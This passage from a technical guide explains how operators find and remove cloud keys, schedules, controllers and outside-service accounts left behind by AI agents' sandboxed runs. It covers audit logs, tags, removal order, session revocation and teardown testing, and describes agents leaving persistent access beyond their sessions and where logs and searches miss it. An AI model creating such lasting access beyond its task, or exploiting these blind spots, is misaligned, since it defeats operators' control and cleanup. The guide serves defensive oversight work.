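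Anthropic's fix was a proxy that accepts only requests with the token issued to that session, so it now checks both the site and the account the agent is using. This was practical because Anthropic runs both the agent and the service. An operator wanting the same check for GitHub, Hugging Face and a dozen other sites would have to decrypt the traffic to each and recognise how each one identifies its users. Even then, the agent might publish something lasting through the account it is supposed to use.

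If an agent's login details have not survived, the operator usually needs outside help to remove what the agent created on another company's service, as AISI needed GitHub's.

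## Finding and removing what was left behind

Suppose agents have been working in the nightly report's AWS account for months, without leases, a broker or separate accounts. The account now has 40 access keys, 200 schedules and a few dozen machines, and engineers created most of them. Before removing anything, the operator has to find out which ones came from an agent's run.

### Tracing an object to a run

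The audit log is usually the best place to look. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records who signed each request, when, and with what parameters. If agents and engineers share one role, their entries look alike. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with an easily searchable name.

That separates agents from people but doesn't distinguish one run from another. To do that, the orchestrator can attach the run's ID, such as run-4127, when it obtains the run's credentials. AWS has two fields that can hold the ID. The role session name is a label the caller chooses when assuming a role, so an agent that assumes a second role can choose a new one. The source identity can't be changed once set and carries over to any further roles, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. Searching for it therefore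 finds the run's requests even if the agent switched roles several times. AWS doesn't control what goes in the source identity field, so the orchestrator should fill it in before the agent receives the credentials.

CloudTrail doesn't record the source identity when an AWS service acts on someone's behalf. The entry for creating the nightly schedule would include run-4127, but the entries for what the job does at 2 a.m. would not, and neither would the entries for machines that a controller requests. So the operator has to start from each object the run created and check what that object has created since.

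AWS can also mark requests as coming from an agent. If the agent uses one of the servers that AWS runs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, the log entry includes that server's name. But AWS warns that an agent with a shell can call AWS directly, and those requests aren't marked. Most sandboxed agents have a shell, so an unmarked request may still come from an agent.

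Logs also have gaps. According to AWS, CloudTrail's default history covers 90 days and displays one Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) at a time. The record of an agent creating the nightly report on 1 March would disappear from that history at the end of May, before the hundredth run. To keep a longer record, the operator must set up a trail, which copies entries from all Regions into storage. By default, even a trail leaves out data events, including each start of a Lambda function, so it would show that someone created the job but not that it is still running.

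### Tags and inventories

Tags are labels on the resources themselves. tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue* recommends tagging everything an agent creates with a stable agent ID, so that one query can find it all later. The post estimates that deleting an agent's code removes perhaps a fifth of what the agent created, but gives no data. It also warns that a team that starts tagging today will still have to search by hand for everything older agents made. The tag should include the run's ID as well, so that a team can clean up after a single session.

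AWS's automatic "createdBy" tag isn't much help in finding what an agent left behind. AWS applies it on a best-effort basis in certain Regions, and only to resources created after someone turns it on. The tag appears only in the billing console and its reports. It covers resources such as machines and load balancers, but not Lambda functions, schedules or access keys.

Even if the operator tags an object, a search by tag may not return it. AWS's *GetResources* request, which looks up resources by tag, covers one Region at a time and leaves out anything that has never had a tag. It also returns nothing for Auto Scaling groups, the controllers described earlier, even though they can have tags, according to AWS's list of supported services. An operator relying on this search could delete a run's machines and miss the controller that replaces them.

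Operators can find untagged objects by listing everything in the account before and after the run and comparing the two lists. Every new object belongs to the run if the account was used for nothing else, but in a shared account the new objects also include any that engineers created in the meantime. The comparison has to cover settings as well as names, since an agent may have added a trigger to an existing function or new permissions to an existing role.

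Resource Explorer is AWS's tool for finding resources, but AWS's *Troubleshooting Resource Explorer search issues* lists many reasons why a resource might not appear. The first indexing can take up to 36 hours, a new resource can take a few minutes, and some types aren't supported. A tag search can also miss a queue trigger, because Resource Explorer can't use tags to filter the records that connect Lambda functions to queues. Querying each service directly for its keys, schedules, functions and controllers in every Region is safer, with Resource Explorer as a second check.

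None of these methods covers other companies' services. *Credentials Residue* gives the example of a discontinued meeting summariser that still has access to a company's Google Workspace months after the team deleted its code. To find such leftovers, the operator has to search the session's transcript and the sandbox's network logs, if the platform kept them. A proxy's log should list any site where the agent signed up, even if the proxy did not identify what the request was for.

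### The order of removal

The order matters because some leftovers can recreate others while the operator is working.

1. Preserve the evidence. Export the logs and save the definitions of schedules, functions and roles, along with copies of any disks that matter. Deleting a schedule also deletes the record of what it was set to do.
2. Block the run's identities. A policy that denies every request with the run's source identity stops anyone from creating more objects with its credentials. It destroys nothing, so if a leftover is doing harm, this step should come first.
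3. Disable triggers and controllers. The nightly job runs under its own execution role, which the block on the run's identity doesn't affect. Controllers need their declared number set to zero, or they will replace whatever the operator deletes.
4. End sessions and keys, including the sessions of jobs that are still running. A trigger that is still active would simply start another session.
5. Delete the resources. The clean-up program's own role has to go last. Cloud Posse's *How to delete AWS accounts*, a guide from a cloud consultancy, leaves all identities and roles until the end for this reason.
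6. Check again, using the same searches and at least one other.

The last step is easy to skip after a large clean-up. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts within hours on 20 July 2026, but nine days later it found one more model version to shut down.

### Sessions that outlive a key

Disabling an AWS access key or deleting a Google service account key does not necessarily end the access that someone obtained with it. If an agent uses an AWS access key at 13:50 to get a 12-hour session token and the operator disables the key at 14:05, the session can keep working until 01:50 the next day because it has its own secret.

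The temporary credentials for such a session stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything makes them useless. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* describes these credentials as impossible to revoke, while *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them, and both are right in a sense.

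The policy can depend on when AWS issued the credential. Every request signed with a temporary credential includes its issue time, and AWS refuses the request if

$$t_{\text{issued}} < t_{\text{cutoff}}$$

An administrator can revoke a role's active sessions with one button in the web console. AWS then attaches a policy to the role that blocks sessions started before a cutoff about 30 seconds in the future. The cutoff is set ahead because the policy takes time to spread, and someone might obtain a new session before it does. Sessions that start after the cutoff work normally, so the administrator has to turn off the triggers first. Otherwise, if the nightly schedule fires a minute later, its job gets new credentials that the policy doesn't cover.

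The cutoff ends everyone's sessions under that role, which can interrupt engineers' work. To end only one run's sessions, the administrator can deny its source identity instead. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* also describes denying access by session name, but an agent that has switched roles may have a different session name.

A request signed with a long-lived key has no issue time, so the cutoff doesn't affect it. The operator in the example therefore has to disable the key and also attach the cutoff policy to the user who owns it. As with boundaries, the policy has to deny access explicitly, because a resource's own policy may still grant access to a user whose permissions have only been removed. Policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect.

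This method can't reach some sessions. AWS doesn't let customers revoke the sessions of service-linked roles, which belong to AWS's own services, or change the permissions of session tokens obtained as the account's root user. For a Google service account, the operator has to remove the account's permissions instead.

### When a clean inventory is decisive

Suppose the platform destroys a sandbox at 14:00. The last temporary credential from the run expires at 15:00, and log entries can arrive up to 15 minutes late. At 14:05, the operator checks the logs and the account and finds nothing.

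That result proves little. The log entry for a key that the agent created at 13:58 might not arrive until 14:13. And if a copy of the credential left the sandbox, someone could use it at 14:59 to create a schedule, and the entry for that might not arrive until 15:14. A check after 15:15 covers everything that the run's credentials could have done:

| Time | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The sandbox is gone, but a copy of the credential may still work |
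| 14:05 | First check; recent requests may be missing, and new ones are still possible |
| 15:00 | The last credential expires, so no new requests can succeed |
| 15:15 | The last log entries have arrived, and a check is decisive |

In general, the earliest decisive check is at

$$t_{\text{decisive}} = t_{\text{last}} + d$$

where $t_{\text{last}}$ is the time when the run's last credential stops working, and $d$ is the longest delay in any log or inventory that the operator relies on.

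The operator can run the decisive check sooner by ending the sessions early. If an administrator denies the run's source identity at 14:05 and the policy takes full effect by 14:10, the check can take place at 14:25 instead of 15:15.

The rule assumes that no credential lasts longer. An access key breaks that assumption, and so does a trigger or controller, because the jobs or machines it starts keep getting new credentials from AWS. If the check at 15:15 finds a key, the operator has to disable it, end any sessions obtained with it and restart the 15-minute wait. If all of that takes effect by 15:25, the next decisive check would be at 15:40. If the key is at a company whose logs the operator never looks at, the 15:15 check will wrongly indicate that nothing is left.

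The 15 minutes is also an assumption, taken from AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* for its Chinese Regions, which give it as the typical limit. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured the delay over a week in the accounts of the security company Tracebit. The average was about two and a half minutes, and fewer than one entry in 3,000 took more than ten minutes. But the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox couldn't find out why. Other companies' accounts may behave differently.

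So 15 minutes is a reasonable value for $d$ in routine clean-up, and a second check the next day would catch most of what the first one missed. An operator who relied on Resource Explorer alone would need a much larger value, because AWS allows up to 36 hours for a change to spread through it. That would move the decisive check from 15:15 on Monday to 03:00 on Wednesday.

### Clean-up tools and recycled accounts

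An operator with many accounts can automate this work with aws-nuke, an open-source program that deletes everything it can find in an AWS account. According to its *Overview*, the program probably doesn't cover every type of resource, so a successful run doesn't prove that the account is empty.

Most of aws-nuke's safety features are meant to stop users from deleting everything in the wrong account. According to its *Caution and Warning*, the program only lists resources unless the user adds an option to delete them. It makes the user type the account's name twice, refuses accounts with "prod" in their names, and requires a list of accounts it must never touch. Its developers still advise against using it on any account where losing everything would be unacceptable. An automatic clean-up has nobody to type the name, so it has to skip that confirmation and rely more on the other checks.

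Limiting a deletion to one type of resource can still delete other types. A similar tool, cloud-nuke, can be set to delete only "rds" resources, which are AWS's managed databases. Without a configuration file, it also deletes databases from two other AWS products, Neptune and DocumentDB, because all three share the same interface.

AWS offers a more complete system, Innovation Sandbox, which lends people an account for a limited time and then cleans it for the next user. It runs aws-nuke repeatedly, by default until three passes have succeeded. AWS's *Account Cleaner components* explains that some deletions fail until another object is gone, and that deleting things can create new ones, such as a final copy of a database. In the current version, AWS also checks the account after the last pass. An account that fails is quarantined until an administrator deals with it.

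The UK government's digital office runs its own version. According to co-cddo's *Lease Lifecycle*, when a loan ends, the system first removes the user's access, then moves the account to a group where a policy blocks new resources, and finally starts deleting. That is close to the order above, though the page describes no step for preserving evidence. The office also has a policy that limits users to services that aws-nuke supports, so they shouldn't be able to create resources that the tool can't delete.

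These systems need exceptions because some objects in each account belong to the company's own security and management tools. When an account fails the clean-up, AWS's *Administrator Guide* tells administrators to find which resource types caused the failure and add filters so that aws-nuke ignores them. This gets the account out of quarantine, but a filter that covers a whole resource type would also keep anything of that type that an agent left behind, and the next user would inherit it. Filters should therefore name individual objects where possible.

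The opposite mistake is to delete something people need. A tag can show which run created a database, but not that the finance team started using it last month. The UK's Ministry of Justice reduces this risk in its development environments by keeping the definitions of wanted resources in code. Every Sunday it wipes the environments configured for this and, on request, rebuilds them from the code, according to its *Auto-nuke and redeploy development environments on weekly basis*. Anything an agent created there outside that code would last a week at most. Code can recreate a database but not the data in it, so the method suits test environments better than an account with real sales figures. In a shared account, it is safer to disable a suspect resource before deleting it, as with a job whose owner hasn't renewed it.

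### Testing the teardown

An operator can find out how well all this works by planting leftovers on purpose. The test needs an account with nothing valuable in it and goes as follows:

1. Start an ordinary sandbox and use the agent's own role to create several harmless leftovers of each type. The keys can read one empty test file, and the scheduled jobs write one line to a log.
2. Put some of them in a rarely used Region, and have a template or a controller create others.
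3. Add a few objects that a named owner has approved and that should survive.
4. Keep the full list somewhere that the clean-up program can't read, so that it has to find everything itself.
5. Run the normal teardown, and test every item once a minute until after the decisive check. For keys and sessions, this means trying to read the test file, since an object that is missing from a list may still work.
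6. Record which items stopped working and when, then remove the rest using the list.

The two main results are the share of planted leftovers removed and the longest time any of them lasted. The table below uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for an operator who searches by tag.

| Planted item | Number | Stopped working | Longest time after teardown | Why the others survived |
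|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access keys | 10 | 10 | 4 minutes | – |
| Temporary credentials | 10 | 10 | 60 minutes | – |
| Nightly schedules | 10 | 9 | 12 minutes | One was in a Region that the search didn't cover |
| Queue triggers | 10 | 0 | – | The tag search doesn't cover this type |
| Single machines | 5 | 5 | 14 minutes | – |
| Controllers with one machine each | 5 | 0 | – | The search found the machines but not the controllers, which replaced them |
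| Deploy keys on a test repository | 5 | 0 | – | They were outside the AWS account |
| Approved objects that should survive | 5 | 1 | 12 minutes | Four survived as intended; the other was a mistake |

This operator removed 34 of 55 leftovers (62%), but the individual rows are more useful than the total. Nobody revoked the temporary credentials, which ended only because they expired. The operator removed none of the queue triggers or controllers, and planting more of them would only have repeated the result. Planting many types of leftover therefore matters more than planting many of each type, but a small sample can still hide failures. If failures were random, a method that missed a quarter of all keys would still remove ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

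An operator should repeat the test after changing the clean-up program or giving agents access to a new service. The test covers only the types of leftover that someone thought to plant, so whenever a real leftover is found later, the operator should add its type to the next test.
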